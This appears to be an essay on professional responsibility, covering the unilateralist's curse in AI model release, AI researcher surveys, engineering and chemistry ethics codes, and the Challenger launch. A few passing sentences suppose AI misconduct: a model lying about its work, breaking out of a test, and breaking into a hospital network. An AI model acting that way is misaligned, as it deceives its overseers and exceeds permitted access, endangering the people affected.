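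Researchers may also say that their part in a model is too small to count because hundreds of people worked on it. Glover answered this kind of argument by imagining a hundred bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each bandit takes one bean from each of a hundred plates, so no villager could notice what any one bandit took, but together they take everyone's lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit did a nonzero share of the harm.

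The essay *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, from Butterflies and Wheels, rejects the excuse with a shorter argument, that an act with bad consequences is wrong even if somebody else was ready to do it. This assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is whether bad consequences that would have happened anyway count as consequences of the act. The essay is more convincing on why people like the excuse. They mostly use it when they stand to gain from the act or lose by refusing.

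Researchers still bear much of the responsibility for releasing a dangerous model, even if they are right that someone else would have released it. A locksmith who lets burglars into a house can't escape blame by showing that another locksmith would have done the same. The excuse concerns how much good a refusal would have done, but people are also responsible for what they themselves did. MacAskill seems to accept some limit of this kind, because his argument excludes "reprehensible" careers, such as working as a hit man, and one of his reasons does not depend on consequences. If five developers each release a dangerous model because the other four would have, each may be right about the others, but it would be strange to conclude that nobody did anything wrong.

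The excuse that somebody else might have built the model is weakest when a researcher has only to report a danger. It doesn't justify silence, because if a tester sees a model lie about its work and says nothing, there may be no other tester to report it.

### Why sincere judgement is not enough

Even if all developers accept this responsibility and take it seriously, a problem remains. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) worked it out mathematically in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. (This is Thomas Douglas, a different philosopher.) The curse arises when any one of several parties, acting alone, can take a step that affects everyone.

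Suppose five developers have each built the same type of model, and it really is too dangerous to release. They all study the risks honestly, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that release is safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is about 41%. For *n* developers who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. It rises to 65% with ten developers and 88% with twenty, even though each developer is as careful as before.

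Bostrom and colleagues also show where *p* might come from. In their model, each party's estimate of the step's value equals the true value plus a random error. Estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but the low ones have no effect because a developer who is too pessimistic does nothing. In practice, the decision falls to whoever overestimates the value most. This problem arises even if everyone cares only about the common good, though greed would make it worse.

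The figure of 41% assumes that the developers' errors are independent, and they probably aren't. Developers use some of the same tests and read each other's papers, so if one of them misses a danger, the others may well miss it too. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a release would stay at 10% however many developers there were, but in that 10% of cases all five would release. Shared mistakes lower the chance of a release below 41%, whereas competition can make releases more likely. Since OpenAI's rules let it adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release, one developer's mistake can raise the chance of another release.

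The calculation also assumes that a single release is enough to do the damage, which is roughly right for open weights but less accurate for a model the developer can still withdraw.

Letting any worried researcher stop a release would create the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block something. Suppose a hundred researchers can each veto a safe model, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If their errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them blocks it. The most pessimistic researcher then makes the decision, just as the most optimistic one does when anyone can release a model, and in both cases the group makes little use of what everyone else thinks.

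Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less ready to act alone. The most obvious way is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding, although the evidence itself may be dangerous to share and people may still disagree afterwards. Each party can also allow for the curse in its own judgement. A developer that finds that it is the only one in favour of release should treat this as evidence that it has made a mistake, and it should require a stronger case for release the more developers there are.

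The remaining way is to keep one's opinion but act as the group decides, for example by accepting a majority vote. In 1974 American biologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they agreed on guidelines. It is less clear who should vote on an AI model. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act may exclude people who decided long ago that the project was a bad idea, as well as everyone the result will affect.

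One objection is that mavericks have done a lot of good. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than their failures. They also suggest that an imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. The second reply seems a little convenient, since one can get almost any answer by choosing the voters. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that acting alone may have been good for humanity on balance, in ages when people deferred too much to authority.

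The objection matters less for AI researchers than it first appears. A tester who reports a danger to colleagues leaves them free to disagree, so reporting does not carry the curse in the way that releasing or vetoing does. The curse is a reason not to rely on each developer's private conscience to decide when a model is safe. In a conference abstract, *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research*, Douglas makes the compatible point that, in science generally, the scientific community as a whole has more demanding obligations than individual scientists do.

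### What researchers think

Researchers have been fairly open to limits on publication for some time. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. Some review of risky work before publication had the support of 59%, though only 20% supported it strongly, and 22% thought that researchers must always share the trained model. The people who attacked OpenAI for breaking with openness therefore did not represent the whole field, although supporting review in general is different from approving of what OpenAI did.

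Responsibility for misuse was more divisive. In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers who work on language whether it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. Solaiman reported an even split on a slightly different question, whether professionals should be responsible for the misuse. Someone could think it wrong to release such a system and still hold only the misuser responsible for the damage. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, when far fewer people outside the field had used a language model, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

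The most recent large survey is University College London's *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed answers from 4,260 researchers. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects in the world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, who had seen developers of other technologies shift responsibility on to users. The answers are hard to interpret because "the people who create AI systems" could mean the engineers or the executives. Also, 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so many of them may have been thinking of other people's work rather than their own.

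Other answers are hard to reconcile with that one. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what worried people most about AI, nearly a quarter of the replies mentioned some form of bad or careless use, and fewer mentioned the technology or its makers. The team sees this as some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses. Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source. The survey did not define "open source", but if respondents meant open weights, some of them must want creators to be responsible for systems that the creators could no longer control.

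Hinton's excuse may have many sympathisers too. About half of the respondents (51%) thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define that term either, but it usually means AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Perhaps they saw no point in holding back from something that was going to happen anyway, or perhaps enthusiasts are readier to believe that it will happen, but the survey doesn't show which.

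The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, adds that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely. It also reports that researchers want the public involved once the technology exists rather than while its direction is still open.

These answers date from June and July 2024, and only about 8% of the people invited took part. A new survey might get different answers, particularly from researchers who have since watched a model break out of a test. O'Donovan and colleagues worry that such researchers will become harder to hear from as companies, which have reasons for secrecy, take over more of the field.

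## What do engineering codes require when an engineer thinks something is unsafe?

Engineers have written rules for cases where a manager hears a safety warning and goes ahead anyway. One widely used American set is the *Code of Ethics for Engineers* (July 2019 version) from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents engineers who hold a state licence.

### The NSPE code, clause by clause

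The code opens with six basic duties. The first, the public safety clause, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Engineers must also serve their employer as faithful agents, but "paramount" means that public safety comes first when the two duties conflict.

Under the second clause, on competence, engineers may take on work only if their education or experience qualifies them in the technical field involved, and they may not sign plans on subjects they don't understand. For example, someone who designs foundations shouldn't approve the wiring. One engineer can sign for the whole of a large project if the engineers who prepared each technical part sign for their own. The clause is about technical fields, and whether it should also make engineers hesitate over moral and political judgements is a separate question.

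The rules about paperwork probably matter more from day to day. Engineers may approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards. Suppose a developer wants thinner beams than the building regulations allow. The engineer must refuse to complete or sign the plans, and if the developer insists, must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. Failure to meet the standard is enough reason to refuse, so the engineer doesn't have to prove that the building would fall down.

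Under Rule II.1.a, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". The rule doesn't specify which authority that is, and it doesn't require the engineer to get the decision reversed.

Other American societies have had weaker rules than NSPE. *Summary of US Engineering Societies' Codes of Ethics*, from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of the licensing boards, sets out the versions in use in 2019. The civil and mechanical engineers' societies required an overruled engineer only to tell the client or employer about the possible consequences. The chemical engineers' institute added that members should "consider further disclosure, if warranted". An engineer who warned only the boss might therefore have satisfied the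 mechanical engineers' rule but not NSPE's. Civil and mechanical engineers also had to report any person or firm they believed to be breaking the code, which could include an employer, and this narrows the difference.

An engineer who goes to an outside authority may have to reveal things the employer wants to keep private. One NSPE rule bars engineers from revealing information without consent unless the law or the code authorises or requires it. A later clause forbids disclosing information about business affairs or technical processes without consent, and lists no exceptions. The NSPE Board of Ethical Review, a panel that applies the code to particular cases, has held that engineers are released from confidentiality when they have a legal or ethical responsibility to disclose something. But it admitted that its earlier rulings had not made clear which parts of the code release them.

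In an older ruling, the NSPE Board of Ethical Review decided that an engineer it called Doe had to report his findings to a public authority once he learned it was holding a hearing. The Board reasoned that warning the authority of an apparent danger would not disclose the client's technical processes or business affairs. That reasoning seems a little generous, because it is hard to explain a danger without describing its cause. Still, this exception to confidentiality covers telling the responsible authority, not publishing everything.

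### A duty to report and a right to report

The Board has also ruled on how far engineers must go when managers reject their concerns. In Case 82-5, an engineer at a large defence contractor reviewed subcontractors' plans and found one set badly deficient. He urged his managers to reject it because he thought it would cause excessive cost and delay. They refused, and when he persisted, they put a critical memo in his file, then placed him on three months' probation and threatened to dismiss him.

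The NSPE Board of Ethical Review ruled that the engineer had no ethical obligation to continue his campaign or report his concerns to an outside authority, but that he had an "ethical right" to do so as a matter of personal conscience. He had no obligation because he alleged wasted public money, not danger. The Board could have dismissed the case on that ground alone, but thought this too narrow, since large public expenditure affects the public's "welfare", which the code also protects. It compared an earlier case in which engineers objected to the redesign of a commercial product that posed no threat to health or safety. In that case, the Board had ruled that the redesign was a business decision for management and that the engineers had no ethical ground to question it.

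The Board ruled differently in a later case, reproduced in *NSPE Verdict*, a page of course material from TU Delft. A city engineer knew that her town was illegally contaminating the water supply. She told the city administrator and some members of the council, who did nothing, and she then declined further responsibility for the plant. The Board held that she was obliged to do considerably more. The officials she had told were the ones ignoring the law, so they could not be the "proper authorities". She should have gone to the state, probably to its water pollution agency, once she was reasonably certain that the city would not act and judged that there was a probable danger to the public. The Board thought that her silence made her something like an accessory.

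The NSPE Board of Ethical Review has since interpreted these two rulings as distinguishing apparent improprieties from a "probable or imminent danger" to public health and safety. By this standard, an AI tester who thought a new model was a waste of the company's money would have at most a right to complain outside the company, but one who had watched the model break into a hospital's network would have a duty to do so if their manager still meant to release it.

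The Board accepted in both cases that an engineer who blows the whistle may well lose their job. In the second, it said that it would fail the profession if it let that risk change its answer. This view is easier for a panel to take than for the engineer, who may have to find new work. The Board's opinions also have limited standing, as NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that they are not legal advice and that those from before 1980 may no longer be valid.

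### Two British codes from 2026

The Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles for the engineering profession* (2026), issued in February with the Royal Academy of Engineering, says engineers should make health and safety "a leading priority". This is weaker than "paramount" because a person can have several leading priorities. Engineers should also work only within their competence or under competent supervision, and report unsafe practice inside or outside their workplace. The statement has no equivalent of the American rule about an overruled engineer, and it describes its contents as principles, "not rules".

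But the Engineering Council's statement goes further in one respect than NSPE's code, which doesn't discuss what other people might do with an engineer's work. British engineers should, as far as is reasonably practicable, anticipate the misuse of technologies and take proportionate precautions where the harm could be serious or irreversible. The statement includes AI among the technologies whose risks they should fully consider. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights openly faces a similar question. The Engineering Council also concedes that individual engineers cannot deal with some ethical issues, which need open discussion across disciplines and society.

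Members of the Institution of Civil Engineers have firmer obligations. ICE (2026) summarised its new Code of Professional Conduct in April. Every member, whatever their grade or country, must obey the rules and follow the guidance notes as fully as possible. They must take all reasonable steps to protect health and safety, and do only work they are competent to do. They must also make sure that the people they supervise do the same, which includes understanding the limits and risks of tools such as AI. A member with a genuine concern that another has broken the rules must notify the appropriate parties, and ICE has a disciplinary process to enforce this. According to the institution's announcement, ICE now also gives the environment the same weight as health and safety in members' decisions.

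### The licence behind the code

An engineer's refusal to sign plans matters to a client only if the client needs the signature. In the United states, state law often requires one. Wyoming passed the first engineering licensure law in 1907, and every state now has one. According to *The Future of Professional Engineering* (2018), an NSPE task force report, only a licensed professional engineer may submit engineering plans to a public authority for approval. The engineer signs the plans and marks them with a personal seal.

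This gives the engineer some power. A developer who needs a building permit can't simply overrule the structural engineer and submit the drawings. The developer also can't just have another engineer stamp them, because NSPE's code forbids engineers to sign documents that they did not prepare or direct. Another engineer could start again and produce an equally bad design, but they would have to take responsibility for it and could lose their licence. That weakens the excuse that somebody else would have done it.

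To get a licence, engineers usually need a degree, several years of experience and passes in two exams. NCEES's *Squared* (2026) reports a 61% pass rate among people taking the structural version of the civil engineering exam for the first time in 2024–25. State boards, whose members are mostly appointed by the governor, can discipline engineers who don't put public safety first, or revoke their licences. NCEES also publishes model rules for licensees, which include almost the same duty to notify as NSPE's rule II.1.a. In states that have adopted these rules, licensed engineers have that duty even if they never joined NSPE.

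Engineers may also be liable for their mistakes. ACEC's *2020 Engineering Industry Profile Report* (2024), from a trade association of engineering firms, notes that licensure creates direct moral and liability considerations for both the engineer and the firm. NSPE's code requires engineers to accept personal responsibility for their work, though they may seek protection against claims for anything short of gross negligence. Most engineers would presumably refuse to seal a dangerous plan anyway, but the law helps them explain the refusal to a client. Even a client who cares little about ethics will understand that the engineer could lose their livelihood.

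### Most American engineers have no licence

All this applies fully only to engineers who hold a licence, and most don't. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2024 annual averages*, 17.8% of the about 3.6 million people employed in architecture and engineering held a licence, compared with 62.2% in legal occupations and 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians.

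The BLS category also covers architects and technicians, so 17.8% is not exactly the share of engineers. As a check, the licensing boards' own count, reported by NCEES, was 1,021,124 engineering licences in 2025. This counts an engineer once for every state in which they hold a licence, so the 537,991 licences held by residents of the issuing state are a better guide to the number of people. That is about 15% of everyone in the BLS category. Even if only half the people in that category were engineers, the licensed share of engineers would be about 30%.

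Part of the reason is that many states exempt whole industries. *A Primer on Engineering Licensure in the United States* explains that these "industrial exemptions" generally let people practise engineering without a licence at electrical and telecommunications utilities and at companies that manufacture a product. An engineer may therefore need a licence to design a small footbridge for a town but not to design a component for millions of cars. Fourteen states had no such exemptions when the primer was published.

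In a position statement, NSPE calls for ending the exemptions and requiring a licence for every engineer in charge of work that could affect public safety. In its survey of close to 400 members in industry, 73% agreed with ending exemptions where public safety is at risk, and 10% disagreed. The members may be right, but they are not a neutral sample, since licence holders have something to gain when more jobs require a licence.

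Unlicensed engineers can still follow NSPE's code and may belong to a society with its own code. But they usually have no seal to withhold if their employer overrules them, and a state board can't discipline them by revoking a licence.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the cause was a failed joint in the right-hand booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings did not hold back the hot gas. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, was a manufacturer, the kind of business that many states exempt from engineering licensing rules.

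The Rogers Commission reconstructed the decision to launch Challenger from the testimony of the people involved. The afternoon before the launch, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would be well below freezing overnight and was forecast to be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had leaked past the first ring in two joints. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, thought the cold was to blame. He said that sealing a gap with a cold ring was like trying to shove a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

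That evening the engineers presented their case to NASA by telephone. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Larry Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that they might have to wait until April. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the colder flight had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify the danger when NASA asked him to.

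Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they realised nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch. The Commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against the views of their engineers to accommodate a major customer.

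NSPE's present code would have held Lund to an engineer's duties even as a vice president. According to a note to the code, it applies to real persons, including when they set policy inside a business. Another clause forbids engineers to use a corporation as a "cloak" for unethical acts.

Boisjoly's case is harder to judge. His managers had overruled him in circumstances that endangered life, the situation rule II.1.a covers, and he had notified his employer. NASA's booster managers had heard the original recommendation but not the argument that followed, because the line was on mute. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he would never take away management's right to decide after listening to an engineer, and that he saw no point in doing more.

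Under the Board's ruling on the city engineer, Boisjoly should probably have gone further, because the people he had told were the ones who had overruled him. The appropriate authority would have been someone who could stop the launch, such as the launch director, Gene Thomas. Neither Thomas nor the three other senior officials the Commission questioned with him had known of Thiokol's objections. But it would be harsh to blame Boisjoly much for this. It was late at night, the launch was due in the morning, and he would normally have had to reach those officials through the managers who had just rejected his advice. Another Thiokol engineer, Allan McDonald, was in Florida and did argue with NASA's managers after the call, but they told him it was not his concern.

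A warning to the right person might well have stopped the launch. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known, and the Commission thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts. But people have every reason to say such things after a disaster. Hardy's remark is better evidence because he made it before the launch. He was annoyed with Thiokol, but still said he would not overrule it.

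Lund later explained that he and his colleagues had somehow ended up having to prove that the booster would fail, when they normally had to prove that it was ready. They couldn't, so they gave in. Under NSPE's rule on approving documents, an engineer doesn't have to prove that a design will fail, only to ask whether it meets the standard. At Thiokol, though, people were still disagreeing about the standard the night before the launch. McDonald believed that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. A rule against approving substandard work is of limited use until somebody has settled what the standard is.

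Another warning failed that morning even though it reached the right people. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, was worried that ice on the launch pad might damage it. Rocco Petrone, the president of its Space Transportation Systems Division, thought the company had advised against flying. Its representatives told NASA that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly, and NASA's managers didn't take this as a no. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but it also found NASA's decision to proceed questionable. The ice did not cause the accident. Still, an engineer who has to notify an authority should word the warning so that it can't be mistaken for a reservation.

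### The public as subjects of an experiment

Nobody in these arguments consulted the people at risk. In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued that this was a mistake. They saw engineering as a social experiment on the public, because engineers can't know everything a new product will do until people use it. They therefore argued that engineers need the public's informed consent, as doctors normally do before they experiment on people.

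An engineer can't realistically get consent from everyone who will live near a chemical plant. Martin and Schinzinger therefore proposed two conditions for cases in which nobody can readily identify the individuals affected, as van de Poel (2015) explains in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*. The information a rational person would need must be widely available in an understandable form, and a group that represents many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk must consent on their behalf.

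Van de Poel agrees that new technology is a kind of experiment but doubts that informed consent is the right test. If every affected person must agree, any one of them can block something that would greatly benefit everyone else. In medicine a patient can refuse a treatment without stopping others from having it, but people who live beside a nuclear plant share the risk of a meltdown. Consent by a representative group doesn't clearly solve this, because a unanimity rule gives each member a veto, and under majority rule the minority has not consented.

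Van de Poel also points out that nobody may know what effects a truly new technology will have, whereas a patient in a drug trial can usually learn at least what sort of side effects to expect. He prefers to start from four broader principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. He favours introducing a technology gradually, watching what happens and improving it along the way. A staged release of an AI model works in much the same way, at least until the weights are public.

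The idea reached computing early, in a talk called *Computing applications as social experimentation*. The talk compared giving the public powerful new computer systems with giving them new drugs. It noted that people expect careful trials and informed consent for drugs, but engineers and computer scientists had adopted nothing similar.

The objections to informed consent are strong, but they mainly concern how to obtain it. Martin and Schinzinger were still right that understanding a risk doesn't entitle an engineer to accept it for somebody else. The engineering codes partly reflect this. They require engineers to protect the public and tell the truth about risks, but they include no procedure for the public to accept or reject a project.

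Van de Poel would not call an ordinary road bridge experimental if its design is well known, and the engineer can check it against standards set largely by regulators and professional committees. If the girders are too weak, the engineer must refuse to seal the plans, and must warn the authorities if the client insists. The engineer might instead find the girders sound but believe that the bridge will fill a quiet town with lorries and that the money should go to a hospital. NSPE's code encourages engineers to take part in civic affairs, so they can object at a public meeting. They might even appeal to the public's "welfare", as the engineer at the defence contractor could have done, but that gave him only a right to speak. The codes require engineers to refuse unsafe work and warn people about it, but leave it to others to decide whether the town should have the bridge.

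## What do chemistry codes require, and what stands behind them?

American chemists adopted a national code of ethics in 1965, and it gave their employers a much stronger claim on them than NSPE's code now gives the employers of engineers. The American Chemical Society (ACS), the body behind the code, includes more than 230,000 people in 195 countries and regions, according to *Chemical Safety Ecosystem of the American Chemical Society* (2026). But chemists in the United States generally don't need a licence to work, so the ACS can't take one away from a member who breaks its code, and an overruled chemist has no seal to withhold.

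Kovac traces the code to a draft by P. K. Rothemund, who had called for the registration of chemists after the Second World War, a system closer to that of the engineers. The society's Dayton section adopted a code based on this draft in 1949, and the national society drew on it in 1965. American chemists did not get general registration.

### From the Chemist's Creed to the 2024 code

The 1965 version, "The Chemist's Creed", was only 286 words long. Chemists promised to serve their employer "undividedly and zealously" and to guard the employer's concerns as their own. They also promised to discourage enterprises that harmed the public. A chemist whose company was poisoning a river could not keep both promises, and the Creed did not rank them. Some members opposed the Creed because they thought any real professional already behaved as it required.

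The society replaced the Creed in 1994. The new document required chemists to protect only the "legitimate interests" of their employers, and to concern themselves with the health and welfare of colleagues, customers and the wider public. A new section on the environment came after two decades of bad publicity for the industry, including the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed about 4,000 people. Kovac welcomed the changes but pointed out that nobody had defined "legitimate". A company has a legitimate interest in making a profit, but a chemist might still think its product is dangerous. In 2007 the society strengthened the environmental section and renamed the document "The Chemical Professional's Code of Conduct".

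The American Chemical Society's *The Chemical Professional's Code of Conduct* (2019) required members to be "actively concerned" with health and safety. The latest revision, which the American Chemical Society (2024) put to its council, adds that they should "hold paramount the safety of colleagues, students, and the public". This is close to the engineers' public safety clause, but it covers only safety, not the public's welfare. The council approved the revision in August 2024 by 382 votes to 13, according to the American Chemical Society's *Councilor Talking Points* (2024). The society's website still showed the 2019 text in July 2026, so a chemist who looked up the code might well have found the weaker version.

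### Which of Kovac's criticisms still hold

Kovac complained in 2018 that chemists who believed a product was dangerous would find nothing in the code about what to do next. That is still largely true. The word "paramount" establishes which duty comes first, but chemists have no equivalent of the engineers' duty to notify an appropriate authority when overruled. They must report dishonesty and fraud, which would cover a company hiding test results, but the code doesn't specify whom to tell. If managers honestly disagree with the chemist about the danger, the code gives no instructions. Members must also safeguard confidential business information, and the clause makes no exception for danger.

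His second complaint was that the code did nothing for whistleblowers. The 2024 text improves on this slightly by adding retaliation to the misconduct that members must avoid. A manager who belongs to the society and dismisses a chemist for raising a safety concern would break the code. But the code does not bind the company and sets no penalty. The list of misconduct that members must report also omits retaliation, perhaps by oversight.

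The American Chemical Society has firmer rules for people who take part in its own activities. Its *Volunteer and Participant Code of Conduct* (2023) provides for expulsion and protects anyone who reports a breach of that policy in good faith. Under the society's own rules, a chemist who complains about behaviour at a conference therefore has better protection than one who complains at work about a dangerous product.

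The third criticism still holds, because Kovac found nothing in the code about preventing the misuse of chemicals and the 2024 text mentions neither misuse nor weapons. The closest provision he found was in the society's 2015 guidelines for its journals, which ACS Publications has since overhauled. Those guidelines required authors and reviewers to alert the editor to research that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops or the environment, but included no instructions for what the editor should do next.

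### A company chemist who doubts a pesticide

Kovac tested the code on the case of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that Dow Chemical sold as Lorsban. It kills insects so well because it is an organophosphate, closely related to nerve agents. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most household uses in 2000, but farmers kept spraying it on crops. Researchers found that it could harm the developing brains of fetuses and young children. Dow published a long report disputing the studies, and farmers who relied on it opposed a ban.

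Suppose a chemist at Dow has read the studies and believes them. The code that Kovac examined required the chemist to promote Dow's legitimate interests and to understand the health effects of the work. Dow's managers and shareholders, at least, would probably see selling a legal pesticide as a legitimate interest. Kovac concluded that, on a strict reading, a chemist who understood that the product might harm people had done everything the code required. He called this "at least morally problematic", but a stronger criticism seems justified.

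The chemist would do somewhat better under the 2024 text, because public safety now outranks Dow's sales. But Dow argued that the studies were unconvincing, not that sales mattered more than children's brains. A rule that puts safety first doesn't settle how much evidence of harm is enough to stop selling a product, which was the point in dispute. Kovac contrasts a precautionary attitude, which would take the product off the market because it may be harmful, with a weighing of risks and benefits, which might keep it on sale because it benefits agriculture.

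American food law includes a standard that the code lacks. The EPA sets a "tolerance" for each pesticide, the maximum amount allowed on food, and may keep it in place only if there is a reasonable certainty that no harm will result. In principle, then, doubt about a pesticide's safety is a reason not to allow it on food, just as doubt should have been a reason not to launch Challenger.

Even with a standard, the legal status of chlorpyrifos has changed repeatedly since Kovac wrote. In April 2021 a federal appeals court gave EPA until August 20 to issue a final rule. EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocations* (2021), signed two days before the deadline, revoked every tolerance, which amounted to a ban on using the pesticide on food crops. Growers sued, and in November 2023 a different appeals court threw out the rule because EPA had not properly considered keeping the tolerances for some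 crops. The ruling restored the old tolerances. In December 2024 the agency proposed revoking all of them except those for eleven crops, including apples, soybeans and wheat. Two months later, EPA (2025) gave the public more time to comment and planned an interim decision for 2026. Corteva, which had taken over Dow's pesticide business, had already stopped making chlorpyrifos in 2020, citing falling sales.

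A chemist who treated legality as the test of safety would have had to change their mind about chlorpyrifos twice in a little over two years. The 2023 judgment found that EPA had gone about the ban in the wrong way, and did not find that the chemical was safe.

A chemist's duty probably depends on what they know that the regulator doesn't. The law requires manufacturers to pass on reports that a pesticide has harmed people. In 1995 EPA fined DowElanco, Dow's pesticide venture, more than $700,000 for failing to hand over reports of chlorpyrifos poisonings. A chemist who discovered that such reports had been withheld would have had a strong duty to make sure they reached EPA, whatever the code required. The duty is much weaker if the chemist has only read the same published papers as EPA's scientists and finds them more worrying. They can argue inside the company, send EPA a comment or refuse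 to work on the product, but it is somebody else's job to decide whether farmers may spray it.

### The Hague guidelines and the Global Chemists' Code

Meanwhile, other chemists were writing the rules on misuse that the American code lacked. In 2014 Germany proposed ethical guidelines for chemists to the countries in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, hosted two workshops in The Hague. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Second Workshop on Ethical Guidelines* (2015), 18 people from universities, industry and chemical societies attended the first, and five of them prepared a draft. At the second, 33 chemists agreed on the text. They could draw on many existing codes, 142 of which one participant had analysed. He found that the wording varied with the kind of organisation, such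 as an industry group or an academy, but hardly at all by region.

The result, the OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines*, has nine elements. The core element is that people should use the achievements of chemistry to benefit humankind and protect the environment. The others cover sustainability, education, awareness and engagement, ethics, safety and security, accountability, oversight, and the exchange of information. The guidelines apply to "chemistry practitioners", which includes everyone trained in chemistry and others who handle chemicals, such as a warehouse manager with no degree.

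Most of this is general, but the duties on misuse are fairly specific. Practitioners should know that chemicals can serve as weapons or as ingredients for weapons. They should work to prevent the misuse of chemicals, knowledge and tools, and protect chemicals and equipment from theft. Anyone who supervises others must make sure they don't use chemicals or equipment for harmful purposes. Practitioners should report any misuse they find to the "relevant authorities". That phrase is as vague as the one in the engineers' rule, but the authority is easier to find here because every country in the treaty has to designate a national office for treaty matters.

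The guidelines are not enforceable. The chemists at the workshops meant other organisations to build the elements into their own codes, which an employer could then make part of a contract. Some codes already contained similar duties. Kovac reports that the German Chemical Society's code is binding on all members and commits them to fight the misuse of chemistry. The American Chemical Society revised its code nine years after the guidelines appeared but added nothing about misuse.

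This is odd, because the society itself organised the 2016 workshop in Malaysia where scientists from 18 countries drafted the *Global Chemists' Code of Ethics*. That code repeats much of the Hague text on benefiting humankind and protecting the environment, and includes sections on research, scientific writing, safety and security. This makes it closer to a general code for working chemists, while the Hague guidelines concentrate on keeping chemicals away from people who would use them as weapons. Kovac prefers the emphasis of both documents to that of the American code, which he thinks gives the impression that chemists mainly need to be polite to each other.

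### The treaty that does the deciding

The Hague guidelines can be short because governments had already settled the hardest question, whether chemical weapons are ever allowed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member country may develop, produce, stockpile or use them "under any circumstances", or help anyone else do so. The OPCW has 193 member countries, and by 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

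The treaty had to avoid banning ordinary chemistry. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Thiodiglycol goes into inks and dyes, but a single reaction can turn it into mustard gas. The treaty therefore defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless somebody intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that use. Spraying chlorpyrifos on soybeans is legal under the treaty even though the chemical resembles a nerve agent, so neither the treaty nor the Hague guidelines would have helped Kovac's chemist much.

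The treaty requires governments to declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit the plants to check the declarations. Each country must also make the treaty's prohibitions crimes under its own law. In Britain, a chemist who makes a nerve agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. Expulsion from a professional body is a much milder penalty, but the body doesn't need a harsher one because the criminal law already provides it.

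This arrangement has failed at times. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. North Korea and Egypt never joined. But because of the treaty, chemists in most of the world no longer face the moral question of whether the world would be safer if a particular country had mustard gas. A chemist who receives a suspicious order for thiodiglycol still has to judge whether the buyer really makes ink, which takes some knowledge of the trade.

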